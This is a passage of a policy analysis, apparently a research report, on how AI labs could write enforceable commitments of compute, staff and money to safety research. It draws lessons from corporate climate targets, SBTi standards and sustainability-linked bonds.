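- The standard sorts companies into categories, and those in Category A must get independent assurance of the data behind the assessment.
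- Companies must set separate targets for scope 1 and scope 2 and report on progress every year, according to Nexio Projects' *SBTi releases Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026). A company can no longer cover for rising emissions at its own plants by buying cleaner electricity.

Other rules are looser or leave more to the company. Version 2.0 introduces what BDO's *SBTi releases final Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* calls a "best-efforts" approach, which allows for outside factors that may hold a company back. Requirements now vary with a company's size and national context. The SBTi recommends but does not require that companies match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour, its chief technical officer told S&P Global (2026). The standard also drops the mandatory review of targets every five years, though this matters less because targets now generally run for five years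 and end in an assessment.

Supporters say companies need this flexibility. According to ESG Dive, David Kennedy, the SBTi's chief executive, said companies had asked for help with implementation and that version 2.0 was designed to provide it. *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026) presents the new version as a move from ambition to implementation. A standard that companies can't meet may also drive them to leave the SBTi, which then has no power over them.

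The NewClimate Institute, a research group that often criticises corporate climate claims, is more guarded. In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, it credits the SBTi with stronger requirements for transparency and integrity but finds that important gaps remain. It argued earlier, in *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account*, that the whole system rewards companies more for ambition than for action, even when the SBTi has validated their targets.

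The "best efforts" change deserves the most attention because almost any company that misses a target can point to an outside cause. Google, for example, already says that its data centers are growing faster than the grid is getting cleaner. If the final assessment accepts such explanations too readily, companies will have to report missed targets but won't be held accountable for them. AI labs would have similar excuses, such as late chip deliveries and surges in customer demand. Nobody can yet judge how strict the SBTi will be, because no company has gone through a full cycle.

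### Bonds that cost more when the company misses

A few companies have tied their interest payments to their climate targets by issuing sustainability-linked bonds. The interest rate on such a bond, called the coupon, goes up if the company misses a target named in the contract. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first one in 2019 and became the largest corporate issuer.

Enel then missed its 2023 target for the emissions intensity of its power generation. It blamed higher coal use after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*. Enel still had to raise the coupon by a quarter of a percentage point on ten bonds worth about $11 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. Those ten made up about a third of its sustainability-linked bonds, IPE reported.

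By contrast, most of the 88 companies that missed their targets for 2020 didn't admit it in their reports, and investors didn't react. Enel's bondholders stood to gain from checking whether it had met its target, and because their contract specified a number and a date, the question of whether Enel had a good excuse didn't arise.

The Italian utility A2A also missed a target and owed the same 25 basis points, and the Polish refiner PKN Orlen had to pay more too. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* takes the growing number of misses as proof that the targets weren't too easy, which had been a common complaint. That may be true of the targets that companies missed, but the misses are little evidence about the targets that companies met easily.

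The penalties are small. Before the miss, Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* reported an estimate that the higher coupons would cost Enel around $27 million a year. Enel had also tied several loans to the same target, including a €13.5 billion credit line whose rate rose by only 5 basis points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That adds less than €7 million a year even if Enel borrows the full amount. A company saves money by missing a target if meeting it would cost more than the penalty.

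The contracts have weak points too:

- A penalty can arrive late. A2A's higher rate was to start with the first interest period after it published its sustainability statement. The auditor's statement was dated 31 March 2025, two weeks after the yearly coupon date, so the increase seemed to slip by a year, as Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target triggers 25bps coupon step up* explains.
- Thin reporting makes a miss harder to detect. GlobalCapital describes "very limited recent reporting" by one Peruvian issuer, San Miguel Industrias.
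- The people who collect the penalty may prefer failure. One of Enel's bonds linked to the missed target outperformed a comparable bond without the link. This gives investors a reason to check the figures, but none to help the company succeed.
- A company that has paid for a miss may have little left to lose on that target. One investor told IPE that step-ups might weaken issuers' motivation.

The bonds show that a contract can make a company pay for a missed target without a public campaign or an admission of fault. But we can't tell from them whether the prospect of paying changes what companies do, because we don't know how Enel and A2A would have behaved without the clause.

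### Which designs held

Companies choose their own targets, which weakens every comparison in this section. A company that already plans to cut emissions loses little by accepting an absolute target, SBTi approval and a penalty, while one that expects its emissions to grow will avoid all three. The strict designs could therefore have the better record even if their wording had no effect.

There are signs that this happens. The companies with 2020 targets in Jiang and colleagues' sample had higher market values and better environmental performance than other companies that answered CDP. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found that companies that make climate commitments later reduce their emissions further. We would expect this whether the commitments work or merely attract companies that were going to cut anyway. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*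 (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of selection in the data. A company decides whether to set a target and whether to seek approval, CDP decides which companies to ask, and the company decides whether to answer and whether to let CDP publish the result.

If a company faces a carbon tax and also has a voluntary target, it is hard to tell which of them lowered its emissions. Some companies make their pledges explicitly depend on government policy. The American power company Constellation Energy, for example, has pledged carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements".

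If companies that mean to comply are more willing to accept strict terms, then someone judging a draft can treat a lab's refusal to name a base year or a yearly minimum as some evidence that it doesn't mean to comply. A drafter has less reason to hope that strict terms will change a reluctant lab's behaviour, because hardly any of the evidence from climate pledges comes from companies that had such terms forced on them.

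The table rates each design feature by how well the evidence supports it as a defence against dilution.

| Design feature | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A target that gets harder to meet as the company grows (for emissions, an absolute target; for safety resources, a share) | Companies made more progress on absolute targets in a sample of 1,528, and earlier research agrees. Google and Microsoft still overshot. | Moderate, though selection may explain part of it |
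| A base year that gives no head start | Companies had already met 19% of targets when they set them. | Good evidence of the problem, none on a cure |
| A deadline and yearly pace that the company can't relax | About half of targets changed early, and emissions were higher after relaxed ones. | Moderate evidence of the problem, no direct test of a ban |
| A duty to report the final result | 31% of companies dropped their 2020 targets without giving one. SBTi's version 2.0 adds the duty. | Promising but untested |
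| Outside approval of the target | Approved targets did better in one of six models. | Weak |
| Outside verification of the figures | No link with progress. | None for progress; its effect on honest reporting is a separate question |
| Media scrutiny | Deceptive changes were rarer under scrutiny, and companies with more coverage dropped fewer targets. | Moderate, but a drafter can't write it into a pledge |
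| Pay tied to climate results | Progress was better where the board chair's pay depended on climate issues, with no such link for managers. | Weak |
| A penalty written into a contract | Enel paid despite having an excuse, and other issuers have had to pay too. | Strong evidence that companies pay, little that they change course |

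## Choosing what to promise: compute, staff or money

Companies with climate pledges nearly all promise lower emissions, but a lab making a safety commitment has to choose between compute, staff and money before it can say how much it will give. The choice matters because each promise can leave a safety team short in a different way. A team can have plenty of researchers but no chips, or a large budget it can't turn into experiments.

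### Compute

A promise of compute secures the resource that other teams most want. When a lab's compute is "a single, fungible pool", as Anthropic's is, the same chip can in principle serve customers in the morning and run a safety experiment at night, whereas staff rarely change jobs that quickly.

If a commitment counts only the chips assigned to safety on a given day, a lab could assign 10,000 chips on the day it publishes its annual report and reassign them the next morning. A commitment should instead count chip-hours over a whole quarter. Dean and Larsen describe how a lab could do this by logging the owner, chip type and hours of every job, then adding up the hours.

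Some compute hours are more useful than others. If safety jobs run only when customers and training runs leave chips free, the safety team may get its full allocation in small blocks and never be able to run a large experiment. A drafter can prevent this by requiring that safety jobs get the same priority as capability research.

### Which compute belongs in the total

The same promise of 20 percent can require very different amounts of compute. Suppose Dean and Larsen's imaginary lab has 100 chips, divided among uses as in their mock disclosure, and has contracted for another 100 that haven't arrived.

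| Total | Chips in the total | Chips owed to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the lab has or has ordered | 200 | 40 |
| Everything available now | 100 | 20 |
| Everything in use | 93 | 18.6 |
| Research, plus customer work that feeds back into training | 70 | 14 |
| Research only | 68 | 13.6 |

Including chips on order is the worst choice, even though it makes the promise look largest. OpenAI's "compute we've secured to date" was a total of this kind, and labs now sign contracts that reach much further ahead. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). About $417 billion of that is for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to twenty years. The rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Researchers can't use a data center until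 it opens, so a lab could promise a fifth of such a total to safety and deliver very little for years.

Counting only chips in use leaves out idle ones, which Dean and Larsen define as spares kept ready, machines that are down and new racks that haven't started work. Every lab has some idle chips, but a lab that lost customers could have many more. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's compute commitments stay fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If customers left, a lab would owe safety less compute just when it had more to spare, because fewer of its chips would be in use. The total should therefore include all available compute, minus a small allowance for spares and repairs. An allowance of up to 10 percent would cover the imaginary lab's 7 idle chips.

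The total should include all the compute a lab uses, regardless of who owns the chips, and any compute that someone else runs on the lab's behalf. Anthropic is moving toward data centers of its own, but even there it will lease the compute from partners, and Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. If the total covered only chips that the lab owns, it would leave out nearly all of its compute. Dean and Larsen list outside compute as a loophole, since a lab can do research on chips that its own logs don't cover. It could also use another company's models for its research, as Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

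#### All compute or research compute

Promising safety a share of research compute is better than promising it a share of all compute, although the second is simpler because the lab doesn't have to separate research from serving customers. If safety gets 20 percent of research compute, the lab has to add one chip for safety for every four it adds for capability research. If the promise covers all compute instead, the lab can meet it by serving fewer customers, without taking any chips from capability research.

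Gan models this choice as whether to take compute for safety from customers or from capability research. The better source is the one where customers lose less for the same reduction in risk. Customers also lose something when capability research slows, because better models reach them later. In the model's baseline, capability research is the better source once it uses more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute, even if customers could use every chip that research no longer needs.

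Anthropic may be past that point. Gan calculates from the company's registration statement that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. So at least 73 percent went to other uses in the first half of 2026. But those uses include free users and internal use as well as research, so research alone could still be below 64 percent. The figures are also in dollars, so they don't show exactly how many chips each use took.

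Gan's calculation suggests a good way to define research compute. A commitment can start with all available compute and subtract what the lab used to serve people outside it, whether they paid or not. Anything the lab can't show it used for outside users then counts as research. The lab has less room to mislabel research under this definition than under a list of everything that counts as research, and an auditor can check outside use against accounts and bills.

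Customer work that the lab later uses for training should still count as research, while classifiers that monitor customers for misuse can count as part of serving them. Under these rules, the imaginary lab has a total of 70 chips and must give 14 of them to safety.

The main weakness of this total is that it becomes a smaller share of the lab's compute when the lab shifts toward serving customers. In 2025, research fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending to about half, according to estimates Gan cites. If OpenAI had promised safety 20 percent of research compute, safety's share of all its compute would have fallen from 15 to 10 percent. That kind of drop seems tolerable, because the amount for safety would still have roughly doubled if OpenAI's spending tripled over the year, and a smaller part of its compute would have gone into building stronger models.

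### Converting between chips

Anthropic runs its work on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini reports that the company built its own software to decide which jobs go where. These chips don't all do the same amount of work in an hour. Suppose a lab has 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones that each do four times as much work. If it gives safety 40,000 old chips, safety has 20 percent of the chips but only 8 percent of the computing power.

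The usual answer is to convert everything to H100 equivalents, but the conversion depends on what the chips are doing. Analysts often compare chips by how many calculations they do per second. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* argues for also considering memory and communication between chips when the chips are used to run finished models. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year by raw calculation speed, but the capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold.

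If a safety team starts with a fifth of a lab's capacity and keeps the same chips while the lab expands at those rates, a year later it will have 7.7 percent of the lab's capacity measured by raw speed, but only 4.3 percent measured by ability to run agents. Both numbers are defensible, and a lab that can choose between them afterwards will probably publish the higher one.

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their conversion ratios. The commitment should also name the conversion method in advance and apply the same ratios to the total and to safety's part of it. A simpler rule, which needs no conversion, is to promise safety its share of the hours on each type of chip. If that share is a fifth, safety gets a fifth of the hours on the newest chips and a fifth on the oldest. This is somewhat rigid because some experiments suit particular hardware, so the safety team should be able to trade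 its hours on one type of chip for hours on another. The lab's management shouldn't be able to make that trade for the team. Anthropic warns that it may end up with leased capacity poorly suited to its needs, and management could find it convenient to assign those chips to safety.

### Staff

A promise of staff secures people who can choose which problems to study and object when they think the lab is making a mistake, but those people can leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of future, highly capable AI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo had quit that April, so he was estimating from outside the company, but Goldman names eight of the people who left, including OpenAI cofounder John Schulman.

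If OpenAI had promised to keep 30 people on this work, it could have returned to that number by hiring 14 new graduates, though they couldn't have replaced a cofounder's experience or influence. It would have been even easier to relabel 14 people from its much larger effort to align current models. A lab could also hire a hundred contractors for a few weeks to rate a model's answers and count them all on the reporting date.

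A strict count of team members can also understate how much safety work a lab does. Goldman reports that some of the superalignment researchers could still work on similar projects in their new teams. It makes more sense to count the time people spend on qualifying work, whichever team they belong to.

The safety headcount should be measured against the total research and engineering staff, since a lab that doubles its sales force doesn't obviously need twice as many safety researchers. Both figures should be full-time equivalents averaged over the year, with contractors shown separately. To avoid meeting the promise mostly with junior staff, the lab can commit to giving safety the same share of its senior researchers as of its researchers overall. Vacant posts shouldn't count, even if they are funded.

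#### What headcount means when AI does the research

Headcount is becoming a worse measure of research effort. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

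To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude examined how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Having Claude grade Claude is not ideal, and Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli says that METR attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration to AI, but argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have given its researchers as they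 sped up.

Even under the lower estimate, a lab could keep a staff promise while giving safety very little of the labor. Suppose that 10 of a lab's 100 researchers work on safety, as promised. If each of them directs 5 AI agents while each capability researcher directs 50, safety has 10 percent of the people but only about 1 percent of the agents.

Counting agents as staff wouldn't solve this, because a lab can start a thousand of them in a minute and there is no obvious way to decide how many agents equal one researcher. But agents run on chips, so a compute promise covers their work as long as research compute includes the lab's internal use of its own models. A staff promise then only needs to ensure that enough people direct the agents and check their work.

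### Money

Money is the easiest resource to audit, because labs already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. It can also pay for work outside the lab, such as university research and independent testing. Inside the lab, money guarantees much less, because when teams want more chips than the lab has, a safety team still needs the lab to allocate it some, however large its budget.

The lab also sets the price its own teams pay for compute. Forlini reports that Anthropic made $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If at most 27 percent of that compute went to paying customers, as Gan calculates for the first half of the year, customers paid more than seven dollars for each dollar Anthropic spent on compute to serve them. A lab that valued its safety team's use of models at customer prices could therefore report around seven times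 what it spent on the compute. A commitment in dollars should value compute at what it costs the lab.

Falling prices could lead a lab to trim its safety budget. The price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to a report that Stewart summarises in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A fixed safety budget therefore buys more each year, but so does the budget for capability research, so safety research falls behind if the lab trims its funding. Promising safety a share of spending prevents this, because lower prices benefit both budgets equally.

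Stock pay, which made up most of Anthropic's personnel bill in the third quarter of 2026, makes staff spending hard to interpret. If a lab's valuation rises and it makes larger stock awards, its reported safety spending can go up without it hiring more researchers. The simplest solution is to leave stock pay out of both the total and the safety figure, and to cover the number of people working on safety in a separate staff promise.

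#### The one-third proposal

Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A lab that adopted this share would be promising money, and the research and development budget is a sensible total to measure it against because it grows with research and excludes spending on customers. But "safety and ethical use" is a broad category, so a drafter would need to say what belongs in it.

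The proposal is also very ambitious. Anthropic estimated that safety got about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. Suppose that 60 percent of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter went to research, about the share Gan cites for 2025. A third of that research compute would cost about $2 billion, more than the company's entire personnel bill for the quarter. A lab like this couldn't keep the promise mainly by hiring, so it would have to give safety a lot of chips.

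A smaller promise doesn't have this advantage. A tenth of the same research compute would cost about $600 million, and a lab could spend that much on a large, well-paid safety team without giving it any more chips. A lab that promises 10 percent of its research budget to safety should therefore say how much of that money will go to compute.

### Whether inputs are the wrong thing to promise

Compute, staff and money are all inputs, but people outside the lab care whether its models are safe. A small team that finds a way to detect deception in a model has achieved more than a large team that uses a fifth of the lab's chips and learns nothing. A quota could even lead researchers to run pointless experiments at the end of the quarter to reach the promised number.

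Anthropic makes a narrower version of this argument about compute. According to IT之家, the company says that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute it uses for safety doesn't directly reflect its effort on safety.

Anthropic is right that compute alone is a poor measure of effort, but a promise about results would be harder to write. Companies can promise results on climate because a ton of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, and AI safety has no such unit. A lab that promised safe models would probably choose its own tests and judge whether it had passed. The tests might also miss something that makes a model dangerous.

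Current use is also a poor guide to how much compute safety research needs. Researchers who expect their requests for compute to be refused will plan small experiments, as may have happened on OpenAI's superalignment team. As AI agents take over more of the research, safety work that used to need only people will need compute too.

Gan's model gives another reason to be careful with Anthropic's argument. In the model, when nine tenths of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, giving safety more chips achieves relatively little. Slowing capability research is then a more efficient way to reduce risk, because it gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. The model's numbers are assumptions, so this isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that if safety research needs very little compute, a lab should consider limiting its capability research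 before concluding that no promise is needed.

Input promises are best treated as minimums. A lab that keeps one shows that it gave safety researchers a fair chance to do their work, which is useful to know even if the work fails. To avoid waste, the commitment can let the safety team exchange chips it doesn't want for staff or outside grants of the same value, as long as the team makes that decision and the lab publishes it.

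### Which promises to pair

Compute and staff belong together because each is only as useful as the other allows. Tadepalli represents this with a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed for progress in AI software:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor includes work by both people and AI. Nobody has tested whether safety research follows the same formula. If it does, a safety team with 20 percent of a lab's compute and 5 percent of its labor makes about as much progress as a team with 9 percent of each. Raising the first team's labor share to 20 percent would more than double its progress. A generous share of one resource can't fully make up for a small share of the other, which matters more than the exact exponents.

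| Promise | What it secures | Main gap | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research compute | Chips that other teams want, including those that run AI agents | Too few people to use the chips well | A staff promise that includes senior researchers |
| Share of research staff | People to choose problems and check the agents' work | No chips, or far fewer agents than other teams have | A share of each type of chip, at equal priority |
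| Share of research spending | Grants and outside testing | No claim on the lab's own chips | A compute promise measured in chip-hours |

Most labs should mainly promise a share of their research compute and a share of their research staff, with a smaller sum of money for work outside the lab. If safety research needs less compute than other research, a lab can promise a larger share of staff than of compute, but it should set both shares in advance.

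If a lab will agree to only one promise, compute is the best choice. Foundations and governments can pay for safety researchers at universities and nonprofits, but they can't easily give those researchers thousands of the newest chips or access to a lab's unreleased models. As AI agents do more of the research, compute can also make up for some of the missing staff, much more than extra staff can make up for missing chips.

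## Choosing between a fixed amount, a share and a rising floor

A lab that promises compute to safety has to decide whether and how the amount will change as the lab grows. The simplest options are a fixed amount and a share of the lab's current total. A lab can also promise a starting amount that rises by some rule. The same options apply to staff and money.

### What growth does to a fixed amount

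Suppose a lab promises safety a fixed amount of compute every year, equal to a fraction f of the compute it has today. If the lab's total compute grows by a factor of g each year, then t years later the promised amount is worth this share of the total:

share = f / g^t

A promise that starts at 20 percent shrinks as follows:

| Growth per year | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
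|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 20% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 times | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 times | 20% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The two faster rates are roughly those of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies a slowdown to 2.5. The slowdown hasn't shown up in spending yet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute spending for 2026 would be $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure. The exact rate hardly matters to a drafter, because at any of the three the promise amounts to less than 1.5 percent of the company's compute within three years.

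The table gives safety's share of compute at single moments. For a commitment of several years, it is also useful to know safety's share of all the compute the lab used over that period. If a lab uses 1 unit of compute in the first year and triples its use each year, it uses 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over four years. Giving safety 20 percent of the starting chips for all four years provides 0.8 units, or 2 percent of the total. Giving it only 20 percent of the first year's compute, spread over the four years, provides 0.2 units, or 0.5 percent. With fourfold growth each year, the total is 85 units, and the two shares drop to 0.9 and 0.2 percent.

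OpenAI's 2023 wording allowed both readings, and people disputed which one it meant. Unless OpenAI's orders in 2023 already covered much of its later growth, safety would get very little of the company's compute over the four years under one reading and almost none under the other.

A fixed amount can still work for a few months. For example, a lab might promise a new safety team 5,000 chips by the end of March, which gives the team a definite number to plan around. But if the lab's total compute triples each year, the share those chips provide falls by about a quarter every three months.

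### Why the lesson from climate targets reverses

Countries have faced a similar choice when setting emissions targets. In 2002 President George W. Bush set a goal of cutting US greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 percent over ten years. This was an intensity target, so it allowed emissions to rise with the economy. If the economy grew by 3 percent a year, it would be 34 percent larger after ten years, and the country could meet the goal with emissions 10 percent higher than at the start. The administration also expected emissions per dollar to fall by 14 percent without any new policy, which was most of the promised improvement.

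China made a larger promise of the same kind in 2009, when it pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. Its government later reported a cut of about 48 percent, but the economy more than tripled over those years, so total emissions still rose by well over half.

Growing companies like intensity measures for the same reason. The GHG Protocol writes the most widely used rules for counting emissions, and its slides *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group* (2026) summarise requests from companies and other users of those rules. Some users wanted to report emissions intensity alongside the usual comparison with a base year, or instead of it, and gave growing companies as one reason. The working group split over whether to require this reporting, recommend it or leave it optional.

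A fixed amount is the wrong form of commitment for a growing AI lab because it becomes a smaller share of the lab's resources as the lab grows, even though absolute targets are the strict ones in climate policy. The table shows what happens to each kind of promise when a company triples in size or shrinks by half.

| Promise | If the company triples | If the company halves |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total emissions | It must cut emissions per unit of output by two thirds | It can double emissions per unit of output |
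| Limit on emissions per unit of output | It can triple its emissions | It must halve its emissions |
| Fixed amount for safety | Safety's share falls to a third of what it was | Safety's share doubles |
| Fixed share for safety | It must triple the amount for safety | It can halve the amount for safety |

A share protects safety research while the lab grows, and a fixed amount protects it when the lab shrinks. Labs are growing very fast now, so the share is more important, but a commitment meant to last for years should cover both cases.

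### Promising a share of current compute

Under a share commitment, the lab owes safety a fraction f of its current total, whatever its growth rate. This works only if the total is current. A lab that triples its compute every year and calculates 20 percent from last year's total gives safety only 6.7 percent of this year's compute, each year. Using last quarter's total raises this to about 15 percent. The lab should therefore calculate each quarter's share from that quarter's total, starting with a forecast and correcting it once the actual total is known.

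The weakness of a share is that the amount falls whenever the total does. A lab's research compute can shrink even while the company grows, as in Dean and Larsen's plan for slowing AI development. In their illustration, capability research drops from 64 to 19 percent of the lab's compute, and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Research with minimal effect on capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

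Suppose this lab has 100 chips and had promised to give safety research 20 percent of the chips it uses for research. Before the change, it uses 68 chips for research, so it must give 13.6 of them to safety. Afterwards, it uses 30 and must give 6. Dean and Larsen want safety research to grow during a slowdown, but this commitment would let it shrink by more than half.

Much of the point of slowing capability research is to give safety research time to catch up. Cutting back on safety at the same time would waste some of that time, even if a lab doing less capability research arguably needs less safety research. Such a slowdown isn't far-fetched. When Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute, it said it would expect them to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down.

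### Adding a ratchet

A ratchet stops the amount from falling. Each year, the lab owes safety whichever of these is larger:

- the promised share of this year's research compute
- the largest amount it owed in any earlier year

Here is how a 20 percent promise works for a lab whose research compute triples, halves and then triples again:

| Year | Research compute | Fixed amount | Share | Share with ratchet |
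|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (7%) | 60 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 150 | 20 (13%) | 30 (20%) | 60 (40%) |
| 4 | 450 | 20 (4%) | 90 (20%) | 90 (20%) |

The ratchet makes a difference only in year 3. A lab that expects to keep growing gives up nothing by agreeing to it, so a refusal is a reason to ask what the lab expects to happen to its research compute.

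A promise that safety compute will never fall (a ratchet) is no substitute for a promised share. It doesn't require the floor to rise, so a lab could keep it by giving safety the same 20 units forever, even as its total compute grows.

The simple version has two problems. First, a severe downturn could make the promise impossible to keep. If research compute fell to 50 units in year 3, the lab would owe 60 units to safety. A cap solves this, for instance one that never requires the lab to give safety more than 40 percent of its current research compute. With that cap, Dean and Larsen's imaginary lab would owe safety 12 chips after the slowdown instead of 6, close to the 11 in their illustration.

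A ratchet can also discourage a lab from giving more than it owes. If it locks in whatever the lab actually gave, lending the safety team spare chips for one quarter permanently raises the minimum, so a sensible manager won't lend them. The ratchet should therefore lock in only the amount the lab owed.

### Indexing the amount to something outsiders can see

Some labs may refuse to reveal their total compute, even to an auditor. They could still promise an amount that rises in line with a published number, much as a rent might rise with inflation. If the published number grows by a factor of r each year and the lab's compute grows by g, safety's share after t years is:

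share = f × (r / g)^t

Suppose a commitment grows by a factor of r each period and the lab's total resources grow by a factor of g. A fixed amount has r = 1, and a share has r = g. Whenever r differs from g, the commitment's share of the total is multiplied by r/g each period, so the change compounds.

A safety allocation that rises with a lab's electrical power can still shrink as a share of its compute. OpenAI's power capacity grew about 9.5-fold over 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about seventeenfold. An allocation that started at 20 percent of its compute and rose with power would have dropped to about 11 percent in two years. The advantage of indexing to power is that outsiders can estimate it from a data center's size and grid connection.

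A safety allocation indexed to revenue can grow faster than a lab's total compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew ninefold during 2025. If its compute grew fourfold that year, an allocation indexed to revenue would have risen from 20 to 45 percent of its compute, which no lab would have meant to promise. The allocation would also shrink if customers left and revenue fell.

A lab could also set the increases in advance, for example by promising to triple safety's compute every year. Safety's share would then fall from 20 percent to 8 percent after three years if the lab's total compute quadrupled annually, or rise to 35 percent if the total grew 2.5-fold annually. A schedule like this is reasonable for about a year, after which the forecast errors become too large.

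Indexing is still much better than a fixed amount. Over the same two years, even the power index, which drifted badly, would have left safety with about ten times the share that a fixed amount would have left.

### Raising the share as models become more capable

A constant share assumes that safety needs the same part of a lab's effort however dangerous its models are. A lab can instead promise a share that rises as its models reach stated levels of ability. For example, ptd proposes a share of 25 percent at a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would keep rising after that.

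ptd got the number 205 by comparing disasters. The worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, caused about $700 billion in damage. ptd takes the most damaging AI attack so far to be the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion, and the strongest public model at the time scored 169. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. That is because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Getting from the Binance hack to Chernobyl takes seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points, which gives a score of roughly 203 to 208.

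ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. The comparison also relies on one accident and one theft, and the money lost in a theft depends on the victim as well as on the model. It would be a mistake to treat 205 as a measured threshold. But a number with weak reasons behind it can still be useful in a commitment if everyone can tell when a model has reached it.

The timing is a more serious problem. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that ptd cites, places AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210. By ptd's rule, 205 is only one doubling before that. ptd calls the demand obviously insufficient but defends it as something labs might agree to and a precedent for stricter rules later.

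A drafter could keep the idea and start earlier. For example, the lab could commit 10 percent to safety at today's score of 169, and another 2.5 percentage points for every 6 points that the score rises. The share would reach 25 percent at a score of 205 without a sudden jump, and outsiders could check from the first step whether the lab was keeping its promise.

The commitment should use the score of the lab's most capable model, released or not. Otherwise a lab could use a very strong model for its own research for months and owe nothing extra. The lab might also put off testing the model, so each step needs a date by which the share rises even without a score.

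### What Gan's model adds

Gan's model is the most detailed attempt to work out how a lab should divide its compute over time. It covers a period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during this period is 75 percent in Gan's main scenario and 25 percent in another version.

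Safety research builds up knowledge, which lowers the danger at every later stage. If s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety, the lab learns at this speed, relative to a lab that gives safety 5 percent:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying the models the lab already runs. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. But the effect accumulates. With Gan's numbers, a lab that gives safety 5 percent learns enough to halve the remaining danger about every eight months, and one that gives it 15 percent does so about every six.

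The percentages below are useful for comparing ways of dividing compute, but they are not forecasts, because Gan took the risk figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and assumed most of the other figures.

#### Who gives up the compute

If the extra compute for safety comes from customers, they get less service, but new models arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, new models arrive later, which gives safety research more time before each level of capability is reached. In the baseline, each chip taken from capability research therefore lowers the danger 25 percent more than a chip taken from customers.

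However, customers also have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need at the end of the period. The size of this cost depends on how many of those chips can switch to serving customers. In the baseline, if customers could use more than about 64 percent of the lab's compute by then, it is cheaper to take the chips from customers now. If they could use less, capability research should give up some too. (This threshold is about customers' future use, and it is a coincidence that the threshold for research's current share is also about 64 percent.)

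The answer also depends on how much the lab asks customers to give up, because they lose more with each further chip. Once they have given up about 30 percent of the service they would have received during the period, taking any further compute from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip that research frees up. So a lab that makes a very large promise to safety should expect to slow its capability research.

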